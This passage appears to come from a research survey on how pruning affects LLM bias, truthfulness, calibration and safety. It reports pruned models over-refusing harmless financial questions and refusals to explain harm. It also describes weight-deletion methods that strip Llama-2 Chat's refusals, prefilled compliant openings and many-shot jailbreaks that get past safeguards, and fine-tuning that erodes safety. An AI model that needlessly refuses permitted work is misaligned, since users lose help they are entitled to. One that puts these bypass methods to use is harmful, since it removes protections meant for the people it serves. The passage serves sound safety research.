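The evidence that pruning brings a real improvement is weaker. Marcuzzi and colleagues report that *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (2024) found less bias after structured pruning and more after AWQ. But a single test can mislead, because two tests of the same skill can give opposite results for the same pruned model. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly declined to choose between people after Wanda had removed a quarter of their weights. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30% to 42% on UnQover but fell from 76% to 68% on BBQ. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 73% to 62% on UnQover but rose from 86% to 88% on BBQ.

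## Experiments on truthfulness, hallucination and confidence

Models pruned to 50% sparsity lose many facts and repeat common misconceptions more often, but their summaries can be closer to the source document than those of unpruned models. Removing attention layers usually makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right. There is little direct evidence on how Wanda, SparseGPT and magnitude pruning affect confidence.

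Truthfulness covers several abilities that can change separately. To answer a question about eating watermelon seeds, a model must avoid repeating the myth that a plant will grow in your stomach. To give an obscure person's birthplace, it must recall the fact. When it summarises an article about a boxer born in Bolton, it should not write that he was born in Boston. A model that is often wrong can still be useful if it is less confident in its wrong answers.

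### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, the usual test of resistance to falsehoods, has 817 questions designed to draw out false answers. Each question has one best answer, several other correct answers and several incorrect ones. One version of the test counts how often the model gives the best answer the highest probability. In another, the model writes a reply, and a judge decides whether it is true and whether it is informative.

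*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* reports both versions for two chat models pruned with Wanda:

| Version | Best answer ranked first | True replies | Informative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 38.6% | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 50% | 29.2% | 55.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, dense | 33.5% | 67.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, Wanda 50% | 24.1% | 60.1% | 50.3% |

Each model lost about 9 points, or 77 questions, on the multiple-choice version. By contrast, TruthfulQA scores barely changed in the lightly pruned models that Hasan and colleagues tested.

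The share of true replies is hard to interpret because declining to answer counts as true. The prompt instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and the judge labels that reply true but uninformative. A model that declined every question would therefore score 100% for truth. The dense Llama-3.1-8B gave an informative reply to only slightly more than a quarter of the questions.

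The researchers multiply the two rates, which gives 16.5% for the dense Llama-3.1-8B. That product equals the share of replies that are both true and informative only if the two properties are independent, and refusals to comment make that unlikely. With these rates, the real share could be from 0% to 27%.

A lower score also doesn't prove that pruning made the model more gullible in particular, because the pruned Llama-3.1-8B got worse at answering questions in general. It fell from 79% to 61% on a set of arithmetic word problems and from 76% to 65% on common-sense questions.

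### Recognising true statements inside the model

*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* mainly examines whether a pruned model's internal activity still distinguishes true statements from false ones. The researchers gave the model statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and recorded the activity of one middle layer at the last token. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from that activity whether the statement was true.

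The statements cover six topics, including cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary, and each topic also has a set of statements negated with "not". The researchers trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on a signal specific to one topic. They trained new probes for each pruned model.

They call this lie detection because such a probe might reveal when a model writes something that its internal activity represents as false. But the models in this experiment only read statements people had prepared, so the results measure how well a probe recognises false statements, not how often the models lie.

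The researchers tried four kinds of probe. Logistic regression is a standard classifier. The difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. TTPD separates truth from whether a statement is negated. CCS learns without labels, by looking for a direction that gives logically consistent answers to a statement and its opposite. These are their average accuracies on Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give about 50%:

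| Probe | Dense | Wanda 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 78% |
| Difference of means | 90% | 75% |
| TTPD | 93% | 86% |
| CCS | 82% | 55% |

All four got worse, but part of the decline came from the probes. On negated statements about cities, logistic regression fell from 99% to 72% after pruning, while the difference-of-means probe still scored 95% on the same model. The pruned model therefore still contained the information, but the rule that logistic regression had learned from the other topics no longer carried over well.

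Most of the damage on that topic appeared at moderate sparsity. Logistic regression dropped to 73% when Wanda removed 40% of the weights, and fell only another 10 points, to 63%, at 65% sparsity.

### A remedy that varies sparsity by layer

Wanda normally removes the same share of weights from every layer, although true and false statements are much easier to separate in some layers than in others. The researchers measured this separability by dividing the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, then averaging over the dimensions of a layer's activity. Separability peaked at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero.

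Their simplest plan, called SWL, prunes the most separable layers less. If $q_l$ is the separability of layer $l$ divided by the total over all layers, the layer's sparsity $s_l$ follows

$$s_l \propto 1 - q_l, \qquad s - \lambda \le s_l \le s + \lambda$$

where $s$ is the target for the whole model and $\lambda$ limits how far any layer can depart from it. SWL did slightly worse than plain Wanda. The researchers suspect that it removed too many important weights from other layers, particularly the early ones.

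An older method, OWL, protects layers with many outliers, which are weights whose importance scores are far above the layer's average (here, more than five times as high). The proposed remedy, TPLO, starts with the SWL plan but uses OWL's sparsity values for the first ten layers. It then adjusts every layer's sparsity by the same amount so that the average meets the target. For example, if the combined plan averaged 48% sparsity and the target was 50%, each layer's sparsity would rise by 2 percentage points.

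These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity:

| Version | Logistic regression | TTPD | TruthfulQA, best answer first | TruthfulQA, true replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 90.1% | 93.2% | 38.6% | 60.1% |
| Wanda | 77.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 55.1% |
| SWL | 77.5% | 84.4% | Not given | Not given |
| OWL | 79.9% | 87.8% | 29.0% | 55.0% |
| TPLO | 80.8% | 87.9% | 29.5% | 57.0% |
| TPLO with TruthfulQA text | 80.2% | 88.7% | 30.8% | 57.9% |

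TPLO recovered 3 of the 12 points that logistic regression lost, but OWL alone recovered 2. With the TTPD probe, the two methods were practically tied. On Llama-2-13B with TTPD, TPLO with ordinary calibration data scored 87.2%, slightly below plain Wanda's 87.6%. The choice of probe mattered more than the pruning method, since TTPD on a model pruned with plain Wanda beat logistic regression on one pruned with TPLO.

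The improvement on the multiple-choice questions was tiny. Going from 29.2% to 29.5% means two or three more questions out of 817.

The last row of the table has a more serious problem, because half of that version's calibration data came from TruthfulQA's own questions and correct answers, which GPT-4o had expanded into longer passages. Wanda therefore gave higher scores to weights that are active on the test material. The extra 1.3 points may not carry over to other questions, and the same text did not consistently help the probes.

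Changing the decoding method worked better. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, raised the share of true replies from the Wanda-pruned model to 59.2%, close to the dense model's original 60.1%. But DoLa helped the dense model about as much, so the gap between the two models stayed at around 5 points.

### Facts recalled from memory

Pruned models forget much more than their accuracy suggests. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions without answer options. They looked only at questions that the dense model had answered correctly and counted how many the compressed model got wrong. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

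| Version | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 22% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 53% |
| Wanda, 30% | 23% |
| Wanda, 50% | 55% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 72% |
| Wanda, 70% | 99% |

Zeroing 30% of the weights therefore removed about as many facts as storing every weight in a quarter of the usual space. The comparison may be a little unfair to pruning, because Wu and colleagues gave Wanda only about 16,000 tokens of calibration data, a quarter of what they gave GPTQ and a sixteenth of what Frantar and Alistarh used.

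Accuracy scores don't show all of these losses because a pruned model also correctly answers some questions that the original got wrong, just as lightly pruned models gained some refusals while losing others. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these new correct answers are common after layers are removed and suggests that many are lucky guesses.

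Guessing is even easier on multiple-choice tests. Von Rad and colleagues rely mainly on such tests to conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge. For instance, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.8% on MMLU before pruning and 54.3% after pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, so it kept 76% of its score. But guessing alone gives 25%, and the model kept only 63% of its margin above that.

Wu and colleagues divided PopQA questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They found that 93 of 105 compressed models lost a larger share of their correct answers about popular subjects than about obscure ones. A possible reason is that many correct answers about obscure people are guesses at a common profession or country, which a pruned model can still make. The pattern did not hold on another dataset, where the loss was larger for popular facts in only 48 of 105 cases.

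### Summaries of a supplied document

A model that summarises a document doesn't need to remember the facts, because the document contains them. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, found that pruned models made up less information than unpruned ones when summarising. They pruned five models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using SparseGPT and Wanda at 50% sparsity and in the 2:4 pattern. The models summarised news articles, legal contracts and reports of medical trials.

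Three automatic scores estimated how well the document supported each summary. Two, both versions of SummaC, check for each sentence of the summary whether any sentence in the document implies it. The third, HaRiM+, compares how likely the summary's words are with and without the document. Of 300 comparisons, 284 showed a significantly lower risk of hallucination in the pruned model.

Hallucination risk fell further as sparsity increased. The risk ratio is the dense model's score for source support divided by the pruned model's, so a ratio below 1 means less risk after pruning. For Llama-2 13B with Wanda, one SummaC ratio fell from 0.98 at 10% sparsity to 0.90 at 30% and 0.73 at 50%. The 2:4 pattern, which usually does more damage elsewhere, reduced the risk even more.

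People then compared summaries of 100 news articles by two dense models and by versions pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. Two readers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which summary, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how many times they chose each version, with the remaining pairs tied:

| Question | Llama-2 7B, dense | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, dense | Mistral 7B, pruned |
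|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which has more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Which omits more key information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Which repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Which is closer in meaning to the source? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

Pruning reduced hallucinations in Llama-2 7B by a statistically significant amount (p of about 0.02, excluding ties) but made almost no difference for Mistral. Summaries from both pruned models left out more, repeated more and matched the meaning of the source less often, so they were not better overall.

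Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes facts stored in the weights, so the model has to rely more on the document it is summarizing. They found that summaries from heavily pruned models shared more words with their sources, and that hallucination risk tended to be lower where this overlap was higher, with a correlation as strong as −0.97 for Mistral.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Both quantities change with sparsity, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. In the Llama-2 models, overlap with the source fell until about 30% sparsity and then rose, while hallucination risk fell throughout, so greater copying can't explain the early improvement. SummaC also tends to score copied sentences highly, because the document always supports a sentence taken from it.

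More recent results partly fit the idea. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, Llama's ability to judge claims against supplied evidence survived unstructured pruning much better than its recall did. But that ability declined under 2:4 pruning, the pattern that had produced the largest reductions in hallucination in Chrysostomou and colleagues' tests. Heavy pruning can harm a model's judgment of claims while helping it repeat sentences, perhaps because judging a claim takes more understanding.

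The summarisation result also applies only to models that can still write well after pruning. Chrysostomou and colleagues left out magnitude pruning and two of the models they had planned to test because the pruned models' language was too badly damaged.

### How to measure confidence

Confidence calibration is good when a model is right about 70% of the time on answers to which it gives 70% probability. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

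$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. With no other answers, the ECE is also 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap for those answers is zero and the ECE falls to 0.10.

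Pruning can change a model's ECE without changing any of its answers. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 picks the same one as a model that gives them 0.60 and 0.40, but with far more confidence. A model can also have a low ECE and be no more accurate than chance. If it guesses among four options with 25% confidence and is right a quarter of the time, its ECE is zero.

### Confidence after removing layers

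In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They left the MLPs in place because removing even a few of them destroys accuracy. Removing eight attention layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points.

Confidence calibration got worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, most consistently on multiple-choice questions (14 of 15 cases). In 30 of the 40, expected calibration error (ECE) fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that removing layers shifts the model's probabilities, often by too little to change its answer but enough to distort its confidence.

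Qwen-3 was a partial exception, since its ECE fell on sentiment classification. The researchers think this may be because its confidence and accuracy fell together, in which case the lower ECE would not make the model more useful.

Some of the fluctuations are probably noise. One dataset has only 277 questions, or about 28 in each of ten bins, and chance alone can easily move a bin's accuracy by 9 points. Stable accuracy can also be misleading. Llama-2 scored 49% on one two-choice test before pruning and at every reported pruning level, which is no better than guessing.

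The damage to calibration depends heavily on how layers are removed. *XMerge* (2026) tested six ways of reducing the number of layers in Llama-3-8B, including methods that merge layers instead of deleting them, on all 14,042 MMLU questions. At the same level of compression, its own method raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.010, while another merging method, MKA, raised it by 0.110. With that many questions, the difference is too large to be noise.

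### Confidence after removing single weights

Wanda, SparseGPT and magnitude pruning are much more common in safety studies than removing attention layers, but there is little evidence on how they affect confidence. Tropeano and colleagues did not test them and recommend that future work do so. Wu and colleagues tested all three, but their method reveals little about these effects.

They first used isotonic regression to adjust each model's confidence to match its accuracy on a fifth of the questions. This method replaces each raw confidence score with the accuracy observed at that level, while keeping the scores in the same order. They then calculated ECE on the remaining questions. On PopQA, 100 of the 105 compressed models had a lower ECE than the dense model, and none exceeded it by more than half a point. But the adjustment removes the mismatch that ECE is meant to detect, so these figures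 don't show how well a pruned model's confidence matches its accuracy before this adjustment.

Some of the largest improvements in expected calibration error (ECE) came from models that had stopped working. After Wanda removed 70% of Llama's weights, the model answered only 0.5% of PopQA questions correctly. When a model is almost always wrong and its adjusted confidence is close to zero, its ECE is very low.

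Wu and colleagues also examined confidence in the answers that compression had turned from right to wrong. With Wanda at 30% sparsity, Llama's median confidence in these answers was 0.51 for obscure subjects and 0.59 for popular ones. With 4-bit GPTQ, the medians were 0.50 and 0.60, so median confidence was almost the same with light pruning as with quantization.

Their description of this as persistent overconfidence is too strong, because even in a perfectly calibrated model, half of the answers given with 50% confidence are wrong. The result does show that low confidence would not reliably reveal which facts a model had lost, because confidence in the lost answers was about twice the dense Llama's overall accuracy of 26%.

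Because the errors after adjustment are small, a developer with a few thousand marked answers from the intended task can probably correct a pruned model's confidence scores, though this would not restore the facts the model has lost.

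## Experiments that delete small, chosen sets of weights

Deleting less than 3% of a chatbot's weights can remove most of its refusals, and deleting about one weight in 200,000 can make it much less able to write harmful content. These effects depend on choosing the right weights, and the deletions leave most general capability intact. This suggests that some safety-related behaviour relies on a few weights with little other use. But different searches find different weights, and the deletion that reduces harmful content can also make a model refuse harmless questions.

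### What a deletion can show

Researchers delete chosen weights to learn what those weights do, not to save memory. Studies of brain injuries use similar logic. If people with damage to one area can no longer speak but still understand speech, that area is necessary for speaking but not for understanding.

If deleting a set of weights removes a behaviour, those weights are necessary for it, but they may not be sufficient. A model may be unable to refuse without certain weights even though the rest of the network does most of the computation that produces a refusal. Deletion can also miss weights that contribute to a behaviour, because if either of two groups can produce it, deleting only one may have no effect.

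The opposite test adds neuron activity to a model. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compares models trained only on example answers with versions that had further safety training. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, from the safer version into the other recovered over 90% of its safety performance. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons did significantly worse. This comes closer to showing that the chosen neurons' activity is enough to make a model safe, although it still depended on the rest of the model.

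### Refusal in Llama-2 Chat

In the best-known deletion experiment, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 Chat that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. They studied the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. After they removed less than 3% of the smaller model's weights, it refused almost none of the harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5.

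The result depended on sparing the weights that ordinary tasks need. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores without this exception also severely damaged general capability. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing therefore also matter for language in general.

These measurements may overstate how easily refusal can be separated from general capability. All six tasks are multiple choice, so a model that can no longer write properly could still score well. Keyword matching also counts garbled text as compliance.

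However, a stricter test suggests the finding is real. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, repeated the deletion on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, the graded measure from Souly and colleagues, which gives garbled text a 0. The models averaged 0.78 and 0.64 out of 1, so many of their replies contained usable harmful content. Each lost only 5 points on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that a model answers in its own words.

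When Wei and colleagues did the reverse and removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, Llama-2 Chat became slightly more resistant to attacks that change how it picks its words. Results with attack suffixes were mixed. Deleting weights at random made the model less safe, and removing just 10% lowered its accuracy to below 0.5.

Removing the weights that score lowest on refusals amounts to ordinary pruning with refusals as calibration data. The result is therefore consistent with the later finding that calibrating on refusals helped a pruned Llama-2 Chat resist attack suffixes.

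### Freezing weights before further training

If refusal depends on a few weights, a developer might protect it by freezing those weights while training the model on something new. Wei and colleagues tried this because even training on harmless examples can weaken refusal. After the lightest training they tested, the attack success rate was 53% with no weights frozen and 23% with about two-thirds frozen. After the heaviest, freezing half the weights made no difference, and freezing about two-thirds lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%.

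They suggest that the training created new routes around the original safety mechanism. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical account of how harmless training can damage safety. In their model, safety is sensitive to changes in a few directions, each of which can combine many weights. Training for an unrelated task initially avoids these directions, but the curvature of its loss gradually bends its path towards them.

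Early in training, displacement along a sensitive direction grows at least as fast as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. Damage grows with the square of the displacement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The proof assumes that the original model is ideally safe and that the task and safety are linked through curvature in a particular way. It shows how damage could accelerate, but does not establish that this happened in the freezing experiment. It is consistent with the failure of freezing only if the unfrozen weights can still move the model in a sensitive direction.

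In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) had more success by freezing whole neurons and input channels instead of single weights. They froze the units they linked only to safety and the most important units that served both safety and general tasks, about 7.5% in total. Ordinary instruction training raised Llama-2 Chat's share of highly harmful answers from 0.3% to 18.8%, but only to 10.6% when these units were frozen.

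The two studies may disagree mainly because their training damaged the models' safety to different degrees. The unprotected model answered about 12% of harmful AdvBench requests in Li and Kim's experiment and up to 94% in the earlier one, as measured by keyword matching. Freezing seems to slow a mild loss of safety, but neither study shows that it can stop a severe one.

### A score for weights that produce harmful answers

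Orgad and colleagues reversed the experiment and looked for weights that help a model write harmful content. Their paper is a revised version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, mentioned earlier. The main experiments used instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion weights.

The loss on a harmful answer is $L = -\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to write it. The score for each weight multiplies its value by the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight increases:

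$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by about $-I_{ij}$. A negative score means deleting the weight would raise the loss, so the weight helps produce the harmful answer. A positive score means the weight makes that answer less likely. This first-order estimate uses only the current slope and ignores how deleted weights might interact.

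Wei and colleagues had used the absolute value of the same product, which keeps the size of the effect but discards its direction. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign and average the scores over hundreds of harmful answers, so the scores of a weight that helps with some answers and hinders others tend to cancel out.

They also compute a score on ordinary instructions and exclude every weight that ranks high there. For these benign tasks they do use absolute values, because any weight with a large effect may be worth keeping. A made-up example with three weights shows how the two scores work together:

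| Weight | Gradient on harmful answer | Signed score | Importance for benign tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Delete |
| −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.18 | 0.02 | Keep, because it works against the harmful answer |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 0.35 | Keep, because benign tasks need it |

Deleting the 0.5 weight raises the loss by about 0.20, which multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by $e^{-0.20}$, or about 0.82. Deleting the −0.3 weight would multiply it by about 1.20. These two weights would have almost the same importance under an unsigned score, even though deleting them has opposite effects. The 0.8 weight contributes most to the harmful answer, but other tasks depend on it.

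### The fall in harmful output

The final sets contained about 0.0005% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. The method Wei and colleagues used to remove refusals deletes about 2,600 times as many.

In the hardest test, Orgad and colleagues first disabled each model's refusals and then supplied a compliant opening to its reply. This checks whether the model can still write harmful content when it is not refusing. They ran the test on AdvBench, the collection they had also used to find the weights, and on requests from a separate set called HEx-PHI. These are the StrongREJECT scores, where 1 is the most harmful:

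| Model | AdvBench, before deletion | AdvBench, after deletion | HEx-PHI, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The AdvBench results after deletion somewhat overstate the effect, because they come from the best setting that lowered TriviaQA scores by no more than 5 points. On HEx-PHI, Llama scored 0.67 before deletion, and its harmful output fell by about half. The 32-billion-weight Qwen also kept much of its ability to write harmful content. Deletion clearly works on new requests, but less completely than in the AdvBench results.

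Results against other jailbreaks also varied. For requests translated into other languages and combined with role-play, harmfulness scores fell by more than 99% in all three models. Another jailbreak fills the prompt with invented conversations in which the assistant complies. With 256 such conversations, the scores fell by 93–95% for the Qwen models but by 44% for Llama. With 16, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 versus 0.218).

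Some of the remaining replies were nonsense, such as a single repeated letter, which accounts for part of the drop. But Llama's replies to harmful requests fell only from 0.72 to 0.69 on a separate coherence scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 0.96 to 0.75. Both models answered trivia questions almost as coherently as before.

General capability fell slightly. Llama and Qwen2.5-14B each lost 4 points on TriviaQA. On the six tasks that Wei and colleagues used, Llama lost 5 points and Qwen2.5-14B lost 4. The newer study also tested mathematics, programming, instruction following and open-ended answers, and found these abilities largely intact, so the objection that multiple-choice tests can hide damage applies much less to it.

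### Controls and transfer between harm types

The choice of weights mattered. When Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights of similar size, taking the same number from each matrix, neither harmful output nor general capability changed noticeably. Deleting the next group of weights in the ranking reduced harmful output, but less than deleting the top group did.

The researchers also applied the method to weights that help a model answer trivia questions. Factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful content then declined together, so the method cannot cleanly remove every ability. This control is useful, but factual recall is a very broad skill. Testing a narrower skill, such as writing poems or recipes, would better show whether the ability to write harmful content is unusually separable. The researchers acknowledge that other abilities may also be separable.

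Deleting the weights found using one type of harmful request also reduced other types of harmful output. For instance, deleting those found using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers removed requests that belonged to both the type used to find the weights and the type used for testing, and checked the test data by hand. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped with one another much more than with the set for trivia questions.

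This is good evidence that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights, but those weights may have less to do with the concept of harm than with what models have learned to refuse. Safety training targets all the requests tested, and the effects on harmless questions support this narrower interpretation.

### Refusals of harmless financial questions

The researchers wrote legitimate questions about financial advice, a subject in which models also learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama-3.1-8B refused 2.3% of these questions before the deletion and 70.1% after it. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the 14-billion-weight version now apologised in 73% of its replies and the 32-billion-weight version in 46%.

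The standard capability tests did not reveal this problem, which would make the pruned Llama unsuitable for many uses. Orgad and colleagues present the deletion as a way to study models, not as a finished safety measure. Later trials of pruning as a safety measure have to deal with the same problem.

### Producing harm and recognising it

A model that moderates online content should be able to recognise a dangerous request but not fulfil it. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested whether deleting the weights a model uses to produce harmful content also affected its ability to detect and explain harm.

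At first the answer was hard to see, because the pruned models often refused even to discuss harm. Qwen2.5-14B had refused 1% of requests to explain why something was harmful, and now refused 99%. The researchers got around this by supplying the first words of the answer. These are the results with that help:

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
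| Harmful output, 0–1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations, 1–5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |

Pruning damaged recognition much less than production, which supports the claim that the two rely partly on different weights. However, the paper overstates this result when it describes recognition as nearly intact. The pruned Llama mistook almost a third of harmless requests for harmful ones, and Qwen's explanations became noticeably worse. Without the supplied opening, both models refused almost every request for an explanation. Qwen also refused 91% of requests to judge whether something was harmful, while Llama refused 18%.

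Deleting the weights behind refusal made the models comply with harmful requests, but it also made their explanations worse. One version of Qwen claimed that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. The weights for refusing and for producing harmful content barely overlapped. The paper also reports that refusal depends on a narrow band of layers, while the weights for harmful content are spread across at least half of the model.

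### Safety training and separability

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training itself gathers the ability to write harmful content into a small set of weights. To test this they used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies from each stage of training. They measured how far a deletion could reduce harmful output without costing more than 10 points on TriviaQA, first with the model's own refusal mechanism in place and then with that mechanism disabled:

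| Latest stage of training | Reduction, refusal in place | Reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Selected text | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Long documents | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Training on example answers seems to have made harmful content easy to suppress mainly by strengthening refusal, since most of the benefit disappeared when refusal was disabled. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, deleting the weights suppressed harmful content even with refusal disabled. The researchers conclude that safety training first teaches the model to refuse and later reorganises the weights that produce harmful content.

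The evidence for the later change depends heavily on how much lost capability one accepts. A loss of 10 points is large for these models, which originally answered only 43–45% of the trivia questions. If the limit is 10% of a model's original accuracy, or 4.3–4.5 points, the reductions for the last three stages are 29%, 37% and 29%. Raising the limit by less than a point, to 5 points, changes them to 39%, 83% and 73%, which makes preference training appear to matter.

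Comparisons with other models are mixed too. With refusal in place and a 5-point limit, the reduction rose from 48% before instruction training to 92% after it for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 94% to 96% for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that Qwen's original training text already contained refusals, which would explain the small difference but would also make the model a poor test of the theory.

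Harmful output seems easier to separate from general ability in larger models. Of the four sizes of Qwen2.5 tested, the version with 1.5 billion weights could not lose its harmful output without losing general ability. The 7-billion-weight version could, but with considerable side effects, and the two largest versions did best.

### Relearning and emergent misalignment

The pruned models still had much of the knowledge needed for harmful answers, and training them on a small set of harmful examples restored some of their ability to give such answers. But the recovered answers were often less useful. When asked to develop a tool for creating fake reviews, the original Llama described the tool's features in detail after the same training, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT still scored the two answers at 0.95 and 0.81, so Orgad and colleagues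 added a judge that rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user. The pruned models received many more low ratings.

Harmless training could also undo part of the protection. After training on ordinary instructions, harmfulness was 88% lower in the pruned Llama than in the unpruned Llama given the same training, but only 32% lower for the largest Qwen.

A related problem is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice suggested that someone who was fed up with her husband should steal from him. If many harmful behaviours share weights, training that strengthens one behaviour could strengthen the others too.

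Orgad and colleagues tested this with bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice and risky financial advice. They trained a copy of each model on one of these subjects and used its answers to find the responsible weights. They then deleted those weights from the original model and trained it on the bad advice. The pruned models gave far fewer misaligned answers to questions outside that subject, while deleting random weights did not have this effect. Deleting weights found from a different subject usually worked about as well.

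The pruned models still learned the bad advice just as thoroughly, so the deletion limited how far the behaviour spread rather than preventing learning. It also sometimes had harmful side effects, such as a clear drop in Qwen2.5-14B's programming scores with the sports data.

Deleting the weights identified using harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Answering a request for malware and volunteering malicious advice therefore seem to depend on partly different weights.

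### Is safety separable?

One way to interpret these experiments comes from Li and Kim, who propose that safety training needs to teach a model capable of harm little more than a choice between complying and refusing, plus a few standard ways to refuse. In Llama-2 Chat and Llama-3-8B, they linked 1.3–1.4% of units exclusively to safety. Removing these units greatly weakened refusal but lowered average accuracy by only 1.3 and 3.6 points, respectively.

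The small number of weights is consistent with safety training adding a simple choice, but it does not show that training adds nothing else. In Llama-2 Chat, about 70% of units served both safety and general tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that localised refusal supports a modular view of some refusals but does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. The results for harmful content also suggest that training can affect more than refusal, though the OLMo evidence for this is fragile.

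Li, Su and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge by examining the weights themselves. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, they argue that changing a real safety region should affect safety but not other abilities, and that the region should stay the same whichever harmful requests researchers use to find it. They tested this last condition with ten sets of requests and four published methods, including the scores from Wei and colleagues.

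The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of weights that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in at least one. With the gradient-based score, the overlap was 0.28–0.46 across four models. Excluding weights that were also important for general tasks reduced it to 0.15–0.26. The researchers could not reproduce the results of a method that looks for whole safety layers.

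The searches agree more than these numbers suggest, because a weight counts only if all ten searches find it. Suppose there is a stable core of weights, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any one of them, independently of the other searches. Any two searches would then overlap by 0.82, but all ten would overlap by only $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Ten random selections of weights would have almost no overlap. The results therefore look more like noisy searches for related weights than like unrelated findings, although a developer could not rely on any one search to find all of those weights.

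Deleting different sets of weights can also have the same effect. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, deleting the second-ranked group reduced harmful output too. Their results are better evidence that several sets of weights share a function than that one unique set is responsible for it.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety could be separated from other learning in the way safety training changes a model's weights. They identified the main directions of that change in five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions. This tended to preserve more of both the mathematical improvement and the harmfulness than keeping the part along random directions. Removing the part along the main directions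 likewise reduced both, so these directions seemed to matter for learning in general and not for safety in particular.

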